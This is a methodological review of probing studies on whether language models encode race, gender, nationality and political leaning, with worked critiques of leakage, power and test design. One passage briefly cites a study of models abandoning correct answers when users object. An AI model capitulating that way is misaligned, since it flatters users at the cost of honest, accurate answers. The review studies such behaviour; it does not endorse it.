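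Even the successful corrections are weaker evidence than they seem. An intervention that makes it hard for a model to answer "Asian" will correct the labels of White patients whom the model had called Asian, but it may also make the model mislabel Asian patients. The reported results cover only those White patients. Qwen's "Asian" neurons also do not seem to detect Asian patients. Their average activity was 6.04 for correctly labelled White patients and only 3.86 for correctly labelled Asian patients. They may respond to the word "Asian" in the list of possible answers, which appeared in every prompt.

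The data therefore support only the claim that, in these three models, a probe on the final layer can often identify which of four minorities a toxic statement is about, and which racial label matches the group names, languages and countries in a clinical note.

### Gender in names and in phrasing

*It's How You Ask* compares two cues to gender in requests for writing help, the style of the request and the name used to sign off. The researchers took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. GPT-4 rewrote each request in two styles. One has features that linguists have found more often in women's language, including hedges such as "maybe", tag questions such as "isn't it?", adjectives such as "lovely", and "we" in place of "I". The other is more direct. The researchers also added an instruction to each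 request to sign off with a name, drawn from the ten most common men's and ten most common women's names in the 1990 US census.

The probes were trained on activations from Llama-3.2-3B, averaged over the whole prompt. The probes for the gender of the name reached their highest accuracy, 0.717, at layer 5 and scored between 0.61 and 0.68 at most later layers. The probes for style, which linguists call register, reached 0.988 at layer 5. Guessing would score 0.5 in both cases.

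A score of 0.717 is low for a fact written in the prompt, and averaging the activations across tokens may explain it. If the name is one token in a 60-token prompt, its own activation makes up a sixtieth of the average. Only tokens after the name can pick up information about it, because tokens in these models can't attend to later ones. The instruction with the name came at the end of the prompt, so few tokens came after the name. A probe on the name's own activation might have scored much higher.

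The score could also have been too high because there were only 20 names across 2,068 prompts, so the same names must have occurred in both the training and the test data. The probe could have learned which ten names went with each answer without learning any general difference between men's and women's names. One way to check is to split the 20 names into two arbitrary groups and train a probe to tell those groups apart. If it also scored about 0.7, the original probe would have shown only that Llama's activations distinguish the names. Another way is to test the original probe on names that were absent from its training data.

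The register probe's labels record which style GPT-4 was told to write in, and GPT-4 overdid the style with women's features. Three people rated how much the prompts resembled real ones on a scale from 1 to 5. The direct versions averaged 4.33, and the versions with women's features averaged 3.35. One of these has two hedges and two tag questions in four sentences about a sailing instructor's cover letter. The probe's accuracy of 0.988 shows that Llama's activations distinguish these two kinds of rewriting. The probe might do considerably worse on letters by actual women and men, whose styles overlap.

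In the register results, the probe scored only about 0.5, which is chance level, on the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that tokens start with before the first layer. This is odd because the average embedding of a prompt full of "maybe" and "we" should differ from that of a prompt with few such words. The score may be due to a fault in how the researchers collected these activations.

Register changed the responses, but names did not. The table gives the average reading ease of the job applications, where a higher number means simpler text.

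| Style of the request | Woman's name | Man's name |
|---|---|---|
| Features associated with women | 34.2 | 34.4 |
| Features associated with men | 31.0 | 30.4 |

Changing the style moved the score by three or four points, compared with less than one point for changing the name. The names had no significant effect on any of the six measures of length and complexity for any type of document. They could still have affected something the researchers did not measure, such as which achievements a job application mentions.

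The earlier example of information that is decodable but not used seems to combine results from two models. The researchers trained the probes on Llama but apparently ran the test of names on GPT-4, since a footnote attributes all results to GPT-4 unless the text states otherwise, and the text names no other model for that test. People outside OpenAI can't inspect GPT-4's activations, so whether they contain the gender of the name is unknown. To show that a model represents this information without using it, the researchers would need to run both tests on Llama.

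Both probes were most accurate at layer 5, and the researchers suggest this is because Llama processes names and register by a shared mechanism. But one layer can contain many unrelated directions, and elsewhere the paper describes the two as largely orthogonal (at right angles). Calculating the cosine between the two probes' weights would be a simple first check. The patching experiment does not settle the question either. The researchers replaced Llama's activations for one version of a prompt with those for the other, and its next-word predictions changed most when they did this in the early layers. This swap replaces everything that differs between the prompts, including their content words and length, so the change cannot be attributed to register alone.

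These experiments show only that a probe on Llama-3.2-3B can distinguish two of GPT-4's writing styles almost perfectly, and ten men's names from ten women's names somewhat better than chance. Neither result concerns the gender of the person who wrote the original request.

### Nationality in a persona

Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026), in *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*, report the highest accuracy of the four studies. They had Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, write introductions to research articles about academic writing and language teaching. They combined each of 45 prompt templates with each of six personas, which produced 270 texts. For each nationality, British and Chinese, the personas were a student, a postdoctoral researcher working in English and a postdoctoral researcher working in Chinese.

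The researchers averaged Gemma's activations over the tokens it generated, excluding the prompt. At layer 18, a logistic regression probe distinguished British from Chinese personas with a cross-validation accuracy of 0.968 and correctly labelled all 54 texts in a separate test set. When the researchers shuffled the labels 100 times and retrained the probe each time, the average accuracy was 0.499, so the probe's flexibility alone does not explain its original accuracy.

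Leaving out the prompt's tokens does not remove the persona from the data, however, because attention can carry information from the prompt to every later token. The prompt told Gemma whether to write as a British or a Chinese academic, so the probe may be decoding a copy of that instruction. Consistent with this explanation, probes could also decode the role and the language of instruction specified in the persona, with accuracies of 0.940 and 0.884. One could test the explanation by giving Gemma the finished introductions again without the personas and running the probe on them. If the accuracy fell to 0.5, the signal must have come from the prompt.

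Jackson and colleagues argue against such a simple reading, partly because a classifier they trained on the words and word pairs in the 270 introductions scored only 0.371 in cross-validation and 0.463 on the test set. They call this classifier a "skyline", meaning an upper limit on what the words reveal, and conclude that the activations contain information that the words do not.

But the text classifier's score of 0.371 is well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so it can't be an upper limit on how well nationality can be predicted from the text. The low score is probably due to how the texts are grouped. Each template produces six texts on the same topic, three British and three Chinese. If one British text is in the test data and the other five are in the training data, the classifier trains on two British and three Chinese texts about that topic. A classifier that relies on topic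 words will then tend to predict "Chinese" and be wrong. A Chinese test text produces the opposite error. The activation probe had the same difficulty and still scored 0.968, which strengthens the evidence that nationality is decodable here but doesn't show how much of the nationality signal a better text classifier could find.

Spelling may be one such signal. Jackson and colleagues list "recognised" among the words typical of positions where the probe gave strongly British scores, and their Chinese examples include "globalization" and "specialized". If Gemma used British spelling more often for British personas, a classifier that looked at word endings could detect this across many words, whereas one that treats each word separately would need to see the same word often.

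The researchers looked for differences in grammar and tone. At the positions with the strongest probe scores, they found more hedging in the British texts (3.4 per cent against 2.3 per cent) and more adjectives and other modifiers before nouns in the Chinese ones. These differences disappeared in whole sentences, where hedges were slightly more common in the Chinese texts (8.3 per cent against 6.6 per cent), though a gap of that size could easily be chance. Jackson and colleagues interpret this as a cultural difference that readers cannot see. A copy of the instruction in the activations would also explain why they differ strongly between texts that read alike, and would not require the model to have any cultural knowledge.

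They also tested whether the probe works across prompts by dividing the 45 templates into three families, training on one family and testing on another. Accuracy was above 0.84 in five of the six combinations, but fell to 0.589 when they trained on the basic templates and tested on those about ethics and social theory. This is some evidence that the nationality direction is mostly, but not entirely, independent of the topic. All three families stated the persona, so this test also cannot show whether the probe detects British ways of writing or just the word "British".

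Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that they did not intervene on the activations and cannot tell whether Gemma uses the information. When a prompt assigns Gemma a British or a Chinese persona, a probe can identify the persona from Gemma's activations as it writes, but this does not show that Gemma could infer the nationality of an author who hadn't stated it.

### Political position in voting records

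*Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (Kim, Evans and Schein, 2025) labeled 552 politicians from the Congress of 2019 to 2021, including the president, with their DW-NOMINATE scores. Political scientists calculate these scores from legislators' votes, placing members of Congress who vote alike close together on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Kim and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B for a statement by each politician, giving the name but not the party, and recorded the activations just before the statement began.

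They did not probe the residual stream. Attention in these models consists of 32 units, called heads, in each of 32 layers, and each head produces its own output before adding it to the stream. Kim and colleagues trained a separate probe on each of the 1,024 heads. Since the label is a number and not a class, they used ridge regression, which finds the weights that minimise

sum of (true score − predicted score)² + λ × (sum of squared weights)

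The second term penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers trained each probe on half the politicians, tested it on the other half, and then swapped the halves. They measured success by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order matches the true order exactly and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

The best head reached 0.854 in Llama, 0.846 in Mistral and 0.861 in Vicuna. With shuffled scores, the best head still reached about 0.15, because the best of 1,024 will look better than chance even when there is nothing to find. Non-linear probes, which are more flexible, did about as well as linear ones, which supports the idea that this information lies along a direction.

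These correlations depend heavily on how polarised Congress is. Almost every Democrat votes to the left of almost every Republican, so a probe that knew only a politician's party would already get most of the order right. Suppose the parties are equal in size and do not overlap, and the probe always gets the party right. The overall correlation ρ then depends on r, the correlation within each party:

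ρ = 0.75 + 0.25r

A probe that separated the parties perfectly but ordered the members of each at random would still score 0.75. Llama's 0.854 corresponds to a within-party correlation of about 0.4, or higher if the probe sometimes gets the party wrong. The result is strong evidence that party is decodable and moderate evidence that finer differences are, such as the difference between a centrist and a hard-line Republican.

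Kim and colleagues point out that the models might also have seen the scores themselves in training, so they tested the same probes on other material. Without retraining the probes, they used them to predict the slant of 400 American news outlets and compared the predictions with ratings by politically balanced panels. The correlations were between 0.72 and 0.80. A memorised list of politicians' scores could not produce this result. For 411 political parties around the world, Llama's correlation was 0.53. It was above 0.9 in Australia and New Zealand but weak or negative in some other countries, so the probe measures left and right as Americans use the terms.

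These tests leave open whether a model takes on a politician's perspective or merely has information about the politician. *Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Nourji, 2026) repeated the experiment and added a control that helps separate the two, in which the models wrote each politician's name backwards instead of producing a statement. With this change, the best head's correlation fell from 0.854 to 0.771 in Llama-2, from 0.881 to 0.682 in Llama-3.1, and from 0.833 to 0.692 in Qwen2.5. Most of what the probes detect is therefore present as soon as a model reads the name, even if the task has nothing to do with politics.

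Names can also indicate things other than a politician's reputation, such as gender. Most women in that Congress were Democrats, so a probe that detected only whether a first name was a woman's would predict votes better than chance. Testing the probe on men alone would show how much its accuracy depends on gender.

Nourji also trained probes on 695 members of the European Parliament of 1999 to 2004, using scores that other researchers had calculated from votes in a similar way. The correlations were lower, at 0.415 for Llama-2, 0.667 for Llama-3.1 and 0.458 for Qwen2.5. American politicians from the same years gave correlations of about 0.8 or more, so the period does not explain the difference. Nourji suggests that English training data may mention members of the European Parliament less often. If so, a low correlation can mean that a model's training data contained little about the politicians,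 even if the model represents left and right clearly.

Steering provides the evidence that the models use the direction. Kim and colleagues added multiples of the probe weights to between 16 and 96 attention heads while the models wrote 1,134 short essays on nine issues, such as abortion and gun control. GPT-4o rated how liberal or conservative each essay sounded, and on a sample of 21 essays its ratings agreed closely with the average of ten human raters. The correlation between steering strength and rating reached 0.607 in Llama, 0.396 in Mistral and 0.381 in Vicuna. The effect was most reliable for immigration and abortion. With stronger steering than in this test, fewer than 40 per cent of the essays were coherent.

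Steering Llama's heads in layers 1 to 21 gave a correlation of 0.540, while steering those in layers 22 to 32 gave −0.022 and did not change the slant of the essays. Yet one of Llama's ten most predictive heads is in layer 26, and political position can be decoded from it about as well as from any other head.

Steering also does not carry over to every political task. Nourji reports that Zhang (2025) found, in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, that the direction generalised to detecting bias but not to simulating how people would vote. A direction that changes the tone of an essay may therefore have little effect on other political judgements.

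These results support a stronger conclusion than the other three studies do. When these models process the name of an American politician or news outlet, some attention heads contain a linear signal of where it stands between left and right, and adding that signal to many heads shifts the political slant of what the models write. However, the label describes how professional politicians vote, not which party an ordinary user belongs to or how that user writes.

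### What the labels measured

| Study | What the label records | Cue in the text | What the probe may detect instead of the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, toxic statements | The group a statement is about | Usually group names and stereotypes | The group name itself |
| Hu and colleagues, clinical notes | A racial label for the patient | A racial term, language or country | "Russian" or "Haiti" |
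| *It's How You Ask*, names | Whether a name is more common among men or women | One of 20 names | Which of the 20 names it is |
| *It's How You Ask*, register | The style GPT-4 had instructions to use | Hedges, tag questions, "we" | Exaggerated rewriting |
| Jackson and colleagues | The persona in the prompt | A stated nationality | A copy of the instruction |
| Kim and colleagues | A politician's votes | The politician's name | Party, or the politician's gender |

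These results don't show which categories models represent more strongly, because an accuracy of 0.968 with two possible answers, an accuracy of 78 per cent with four, and a rank correlation of 0.854 are on different scales. The researchers also probed different parts of the models. Jackson and colleagues averaged over text that Gemma wrote after reading the persona, so every token in the average could contain the signal. In *It's How You Ask*, most tokens in the average came before the name, so they could not contain the signal.

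The labels for race and nationality also overlap. Hu and colleagues merged "Chinese" into "Asian", and "Chinese" and "China" are among the top tokens for their "Asian" directions. Jackson and colleagues used "Chinese" as a nationality. Both probes might respond to the same word, which one paper would report as race and the other as nationality. A Chinese citizen of Russian descent would be a useful test case, since the label "White" in the clinical notes depended heavily on the word "Russian".

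The labels these probes produce may not describe the user. Suppose Tom, a white British man who votes Labour, is helping a colleague and types: "Maybe we could write to Senator Susan Collins together? Mary is a postdoc from Beijing. Sign off as Mary." If the probes work as well on this text as on their own test data, the race probe will give "Asian" because of Beijing, and both gender probes will give "woman", one because of the name and the other because of "maybe" and "we". The nationality probe will give "Chinese", and the political probe will place Collins, a Republican, somewhat right of centre. The race probe, the nationality probe and the name-based gender probe would be right about Mary, and the political probe would be right about Collins, but none of the answers would describe Tom. To find out whether a model has inferred anything about him, researchers would need probes trained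 on labels for the users themselves, like those others have trained for users' gender, race and class.

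## How sampling and test design change a probe's score

A gender probe on one model can have an AUC of 1.0, 0.70 or 0.55, depending on the test texts. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, describe an auditor who gets all three scores. The probe scores 1.0 on matched sentences such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", which all contain a cue. It scores 0.70 on a corpus in which about seven in ten sentences mention no demographic attribute, and 0.55 on a sample of a hundred sentences with even fewer cues. Someone who saw only the last score might conclude that the model doesn't represent gender.

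### How the share of texts with a cue limits the AUC

Hai and Li explain these scores with two quantities. One is α, the fraction of texts that carry a cue. The other is s, the separation between the classes. In their model, texts with a cue form two clusters of activations, such as "female" and "male", and s is the distance between the clusters' centres in units of the spread within each cluster. Texts without a cue form a third cluster midway between them, whatever their label. The highest AUC a probe can reach is then

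AUC = α²Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

where Φ(x) is the chance that a normally distributed number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x.

Since the AUC compares pairs of one positive and one negative text, each term covers one kind of pair. If both texts carry a cue, their scores are s apart on average. Each score has a standard deviation of 1, so the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of √2, and the positive text scores higher with probability Φ(s/√2). If only one text carries a cue, the average gap is s/2. If neither does, the order is a coin toss. With s = 8 and α = 0.3, the terms are:

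| Pair | Share of pairs | Chance of the right order | Contribution to the AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both texts carry a cue | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| One text carries a cue | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Neither text carries a cue | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.245 |
| All pairs | 1.00 | | about 0.75 |

When every text carries a cue (α = 1), the AUC is 1.0. When only 5 per cent of texts do (α = 0.05), neither text has a cue in about 90 per cent of pairs, and the AUC is 0.55. Under these assumptions a non-linear probe can't do better, because the texts without cues contain no information about the attribute.

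Models can also differ and still get near-perfect scores. Once s passes 4, the AUC at α = 1 is above 0.997, so classes 8 apart and classes 40 apart get almost the same score. Chen and colleagues trained their gender probe on conversations with α close to 1, since the role-played users were meant to reveal their gender. The probe's accuracy of 94 per cent therefore gives little idea of how well it would do on real users, many of whom never mention their gender.

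### Tests on six models

Hai and Li tested the formula on BERT, Qwen2.5-7B and four sizes of GPT-2, for gender, race, religion and age. For each category they wrote 340 pairs of sentences that differed only in the cue, such as "man" and "woman" or "Black customer" and "White customer". They also wrote neutral versions with "person" or "individual" and labeled these at random. They averaged each sentence's activations at the middle layer and trained a logistic regression probe on the averages.

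With a cue in every sentence, the probes for all 24 combinations of model and category had an AUC of 1.000. With 300 sentences and α = 0.3, their AUCs ranged from 0.67 to 0.73, below the theoretical limit of about 0.75. Hai and Li attribute the shortfall to limited training data. They then measured s on the sentences with cues and used it to predict the AUC at nine values of α. The average error was 0.015 for the median combination and 0.048 for the worst.

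This test is not very demanding. The measured s was above 8 in every case, where the formula barely depends on s, and the neutral sentences had random labels, so no probe could have ranked them better than chance. The experiment mainly confirms that sentences with a cue rank correctly against sentences without one. The templates also exaggerated the separation. When a language model paraphrased the sentences, s fell by about half, and for gender in Qwen from 8.3 to 2.8, although the AUC was still 0.98.

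The assumption that neutral texts lie midway between the classes was roughly right. In 22 of the 24 combinations, the centre of the neutral texts lay between the centres of the two classes, typically about a quarter of the way from the midpoint to one of them. Both exceptions were for religion, in two sizes of GPT-2. The assumption could fail badly if writers treat one group as the default. For example, if texts that don't mention race had the same activations as texts about white people, a probe couldn't tell a neutral text from a "White" one. With s = 8 and α = 0.3, the highest AUC a linear probe could reach would then drop from 0.75 to 0.65.

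The formula also assumes that neutral texts contain no information about the label, which is often false outside the laboratory. Hai and Li applied a gender probe trained only on sentences with cues to neutral sentences about 16 professions. It separated the male-dominated professions from the female-dominated ones with an AUC between 0.69 and 0.87, depending on the model. They treat the 160 sentences as independent, but sentences about the same profession probably get similar scores. With 16 independent items instead of 160, the standard error would be about 0.15, and the lowest of these AUCs could easily be due to chance. If the effect is real, a probe can use occupation to predict the gender of some writers who never state it.

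### When a null result is uninformative

A researcher who finds an AUC near 0.5 needs to know whether the test could have found anything. Its power is the chance that it detects a signal that is there. For weakly separated classes, Hai and Li calculate the smallest share of texts with cues that gives the chosen power:

α* ≈ 2.05(z₁ + z₂)/(s√n)

Here n is the number of test texts, half from each class. For a one-sided test at 5 per cent significance, z₁ is 1.64, and for 80 per cent power, z₂ is 0.84. With s = 1 and n = 100, the formula gives 0.51, so about half the texts need a cue.

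With s = 8 it gives 0.06, which is too optimistic. The approximation assumes that doubling s doubles the gain in AUC, but a text with a strong cue already outranks nearly every neutral text, and more separation can't improve on that. When s is above about 6, Hai and Li use a threshold that no longer depends on it:

α* ≈ (z₁ + z₂)σ₀

where σ₀ is the standard error of the AUC when there is no signal. For 100 texts σ₀ is 0.058, so the threshold is 0.14, and solving the full AUC formula puts it at 0.16. A test with only six cues in a hundred texts would detect the signal about a quarter of the time.

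Below the threshold, a null result is no evidence that the model lacks the information. Suppose five of 100 forum posts reveal the writer's gender. Even if the model separates those five perfectly, the expected AUC is 0.55, less than one standard error above guessing. Hai and Li recommend reporting such a test as underpowered. They also recommend counting the cues and choosing the smallest separation of interest before probing, then calculating how many texts the test needs. For s = 8 and α = 0.05, it needs almost 900.

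The number roughly doubles if the score comes from cross-validation, in which the researcher divides the texts into parts called folds, trains a probe on all but one fold and tests it on that fold, repeating this for each fold. These probes share most of their training texts, so their errors are related and the combined score varies more than σ₀ implies. Hai and Li measured this by running their procedure on pure noise. A test that should have given false positives 5 per cent of the time gave them 7 to 11 per cent of the time, and 22 to 37 per cent when Hai and Li treated five re-divisions of the same texts as independent experiments. Using 1.4σ₀ in place of σ₀ brought the false-positive rate below 5 per cent.

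### Control tasks and shuffled labels

A high score needs checking too, because a probe with thousands of weights can memorise labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced what became a standard check. They probed ELMo, a language model older than the transformers in this field, for parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always count as a verb. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising each word's label. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

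| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task (per cent) | Control task (per cent) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate, but the neural network could have reached its score largely by memorising words. Selectivity can also change comparisons between layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer, at 96.6 per cent, but its selectivity was higher there, at 31.4, which suggests that it relied less on recognising individual words.

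*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether control accuracy measures the probe alone. Its own method scored 74 per cent on randomly assigned parts of speech, although other tests had suggested that the method itself learned little. A probe can memorise a label for "dog" only if the activations make "dog" easy to recognise, so the control score also depends on the model. This matters less for social categories, where the control is meant to show whether a probe could have succeeded by recognising individual names or writers, regardless of whether the probe or the model made that possible.

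The control has to match what the probe might memorise. For the 20 names in *It's How You Ask*, a random division of the names would do this. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses two controls for probes that predict whether an activation from one step of a model's reasoning will help the model answer correctly. Activations from early steps help more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only the step's position. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label. The other shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, and probes trained on the real labels beat those trained on the shuffled ones by 0.26 to 0.28 in AUC on average. A study of political affiliation could likewise use one control that gives each author a random party and another that shuffles the parties among texts on the same topic.

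Shuffling all labels freely is a simpler check for a different problem. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) trained probes with 8,192 weights on only 100 examples, then reran the whole procedure 200 times per layer with shuffled labels to see what scores meaningless labels produced. However, free shuffling destroys every pattern in the labels, including the unwanted ones, so a probe that has memorised authors will easily outscore probes trained on shuffled labels.

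A probe trained to predict gender could be highly selective even if it detects nursing instead. Barez and colleagues take high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target property, but this inference is too strong for a category like gender.

### How author leakage produces a "party" probe

Suppose four politicians each write ten posts. Ana and Bill are Democrats, and Cara and Dan are Republicans. Each has a habit unrelated to party. Ana signs with her initials, Bill posts football scores, Cara reports the weather and Dan writes in capitals. The model's activations have one value for each habit and contain nothing about politics.

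A researcher trains a party probe on eight posts by each politician and tests it on the other two. It gives positive weights to weather and capitals and negative weights to initials and football, and it gets every test post right. The same texts give very different scores under other tests:

| Test | AUC |
|---|---|
| Train and test on different posts by the same four authors | 1.0 |
| The same, with party labels shuffled post by post | about 0.5 |
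| The same, with two authors chosen at random as "Democrats" | 1.0 |
| Train on Ana and Cara, test on Bill and Dan | 0.5 |

Randomly assigning party labels to the four authors shows that the probe could learn any division of them, even though the shuffled-label test seems to confirm that it has found party. Testing on new authors avoids this mistake, because a probe trained on initials and weather can't use football or capitals to predict party. Researchers therefore keep all of an author's texts in one fold. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) also keeps a language model's imitations of an author in that author's fold.

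Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, trained party probes on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, at least a couple of hundred per member on average. At layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, the cross-validated AUC was 0.935. Tam describes five-fold cross-validation but doesn't mention keeping each member's tweets in the same fold. If members' tweets were split across folds, the probe could have learned individual members' habits, local place names and favourite slogans.

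Two other results in the paper are consistent with the probe relying partly on the habits of individual members, though neither proves it. The difference of class means had an AUC of 0.715 at the same layer. Tam concludes that partisanship takes up several dimensions, but logistic regression can also use individual habits that averaging over each party blurs. When Tam asked the model which party a single tweet came from, it was right 64 per cent of the time. Tam takes the gap between this and the probe's 0.935 as a sign that the model encodes more about party than it reports, but part of the gap might come from the probe having seen other tweets by the same person. Repeating the cross-validation with all of each member's tweets in one fold would show how much of the 0.935 remains.

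The effect of leakage between training and test data varies in size. Probes in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) had AUCs close to 1.0 on data that should have contained no signal, because identical or nearly identical activations were in both the training and the test folds. Keeping such duplicates in one fold removed the leakage. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which probed for errors in reasoning, keeping all versions of a problem in one fold changed the AUC by at most 0.003. Leakage can also lower a score. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used pairs of nearly identical texts with opposite labels. Accuracy was 0.24, far below chance, when the two texts in a pair were on different sides of the split, and 0.56 when they stayed together. The word-based nationality classifier that scored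 0.371 for Jackson and colleagues probably had the same problem.

One of Hai and Li's probes, trained directly on neutral sentences about 16 professions, separated the male-dominated professions from the female-dominated ones with an AUC of 1.000. They conclude that the activations fully encode occupational stereotypes. However, they kept each combination of template and profession in one fold, but apparently not all the sentences about each profession. If "carpenter" appeared in both the training and the test sentences, the probe needed only to memorise which list each profession was on. It might have scored just as well on a random division of the 16 professions.

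Treating related texts as independent also makes a sample look larger than it is. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), a study of demographic identity in a language model, asked 20 questions about each of 12 pairs of personas for each type of identity. It calculated significance from the 12 pairs rather than the 240 answers, because the quirks of a pair can affect all 20 answers about it.

### What the words alone can predict

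A text baseline is a classifier that works without the model's activations, like the one Garg trained on word counts. In *C-QUERI* (2025), a collection of questions from congressional hearings, a classifier predicted the questioner's party with 59 per cent accuracy when the researchers removed the speakers' names from the transcripts, and 92 per cent when they left them in. We would therefore learn little about partisan language from a probe with 90 per cent accuracy on the unedited transcripts.

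*Excess Separability* (2026), which looks for test questions that a model saw in training, subtracts a baseline classifier's accuracy from the probe's accuracy. The baseline sees only unwanted differences between the texts. The paper then repeats the subtraction with shuffled labels. If the difference is near zero, the activations may still encode the category, but the experiment provides no evidence that they contain more than the baseline could find.

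### Choosing the best layer or head

Researchers usually probe many places in a model and report the best score. With 100 test texts and no signal, a single AUC has a standard error of 0.058. If 32 layers gave independent scores, the best of them would average about 0.62. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the effect is smaller in practice, but it doesn't disappear.

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) measured how high a probe can score by chance when the best layer is chosen, using probes for whether four Polish language models recognise a person or thing. The researchers shuffled the labels 1,000 times and chose the best layer afresh each time. In 5 per cent of these runs, the best AUC exceeded a threshold that ranged from 0.72 to 0.74 across the models. A single shuffle had given 0.62 to 0.64, so a probe with an AUC of 0.70 would have beaten the single shuffle but fallen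 short of the 5 per cent threshold.

Searching across attention heads creates many more chances of finding a high score by luck. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, looked for heads that predict whether a model will abandon a correct answer when the user objects. They recorded the best head's score in each of 200 shuffles and used the start of the top 5 per cent as a threshold. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the best of 336 heads had an AUC of 0.677, just below the threshold of 0.678. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the best head reached 0.840, above the threshold of 0.821.

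Another solution is to choose the location on one set of texts and score it on another. *Readable, Faithful, Used* examined 1,089 locations, chose the best on three prompt templates and scored it on a fourth. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which probed models of brain recordings, choosing the layer on the test data instead inflated the best score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case.

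### Faults that pass every check

None of these methods can detect a labelling rule that doesn't match the category it names. A race probe trained on 100,000 writers labelled by surname could pass all of them and still repeat the surname list's mistakes, because the test labels come from the same list. The methods also can't show whether a score depends on correlated attributes. Testing for that requires editing the texts.

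Sampling from a single period can hide a similar problem. *Read My Lips* (2018) trained a classifier to predict politicians' parties from their words in the Congress of 2005 to 2007. Its accuracy was 88 per cent for that Congress and 34 per cent for the next one. Democrats took control of Congress between the two, so the classifier had probably learned how the majority and the minority talk. Within one Congress, a party's members are all in the majority or all in the minority, so testing the classifier on politicians left out of its training data would not have exposed the error.

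Tam acknowledges that she defines partisanship "operationally", as whatever separates the tweets of Republican and Democratic members of Congress. With more of these tweets, she could estimate that separation more precisely, but to test the probe on ordinary voters, she would need writing by voters whose party she knows.

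## Experiments that edit the text to separate a category from its correlates

If a probe's score depends on a correlated attribute, editing only that attribute in the text should change the score. The job-letter score that gave a woman 1 point and a nursing job half a point is a case of Klein's general formula, T + αN, where T is the target and N is the correlated attribute. Both are 0 or 1, and α is between 0 and 1. In a set of biographies, T could be 1 for surgeons and 0 for nurses, and N could be 1 for men and 0 for women. With α = 0.5, male surgeons score 1.5, female surgeons 1, male nurses 0.5 and female nurses 0. This score separates the professions perfectly, as T alone would, but editing a male surgeon's biography to describe a woman lowers the score by 0.5 and leaves T unchanged.

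Probes have different scales, so Klein divides the average shift by the gap between the two classes' mean scores. If half the people in each profession are men, T + 0.5N averages 1.25 for surgeons and 0.25 for nurses. The gap is 1 and the shift is 0.5, so the ratio is 0.5. If 90 per cent of the surgeons and 10 per cent of the nurses were men, the gap would grow to 1.4 and the ratio would fall to 0.36, making the same fault look smaller. Klein therefore measures the gap on balanced texts.

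Two discriminant tests require labels for N but no edits to the text. The first checks whether the score predicts gender among people of the same profession. The score T + 0.5N does so perfectly, while T gives all surgeons the same value and so can't predict their gender. The second calculates the AUC only on texts that go against the correlation, here those about female surgeons and male nurses. This test is less sensitive, because T + 0.5N still ranks those texts correctly and would fail only if α, the weight on N, were above 1.

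### Gender edits and an occupation score

Klein trained probes to separate surgeons from nurses in BiasBios, a collection of biographies, using activations from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. There were 70 standard probes per model, one for each combination of seven layers and ten variants of the training method. In the training samples, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of surgeons were men, and the same percentage of nurses were women. The highest setting is close to the rates in the full collection, where 85 per cent of surgeons are men and 91 per cent of nurses are women.

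A language model then swapped the pronouns, gendered nouns and first name in each test biography. Klein had two judge models compare the versions, without labelling the original or specifying the intended change. Klein kept an edit only if both models judged that the gender had changed, the profession had not, and the text still read fluently; 93 per cent of the 1,561 edits passed. Any edit changes the activations a little, so Klein also made placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms. Across all the experiments, these typically moved scores by 0.01 to 0.06 of the class gap.

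With training data at 90 per cent, 65 of the 70 Qwen probes were statistically equivalent to the most accurate one, which had an AUC of 0.998. Yet the gender edits moved their scores by between 0.09 and 0.42 of the gap between surgeons and nurses. Across Klein's experiments, the rank correlation between AUC and sensitivity to the correlate ranged from −0.61 to 0.38, so choosing the most accurate probe does not protect against this sensitivity.

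When men and women were equally common in both professions, the average shifts for Qwen fell to between −0.04 and 0.05, and the best AUC was still 0.995, so the composition of the training sample had caused most of the sensitivity. An experiment with product reviews supports this. Words such as "I" and "my" are about equally common in positive and negative reviews, but Klein sampled training sets in which they usually accompanied negative ones. Adding or removing such words then typically moved the "negative sentiment" score by 0.12 to 0.17 of the gap. A shift after a gender edit is therefore poor evidence that a model associates surgeons with men, because the probe may have learned the association from its training sample.

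Balancing the training data does not always solve the problem. Klein trained probes for opinions of the service in restaurant reviews and edited only what reviewers wrote about the food. Even with balanced training data, these edits shifted the probes for Qwen by between 0.02 and 0.28 on average. The directions for service and food were close together in the activations, with cosines of 0.65 to 0.83. If a model's directions for race and social class were equally close, a race probe trained on balanced texts might shift by a similar amount when only the signs of class were edited.

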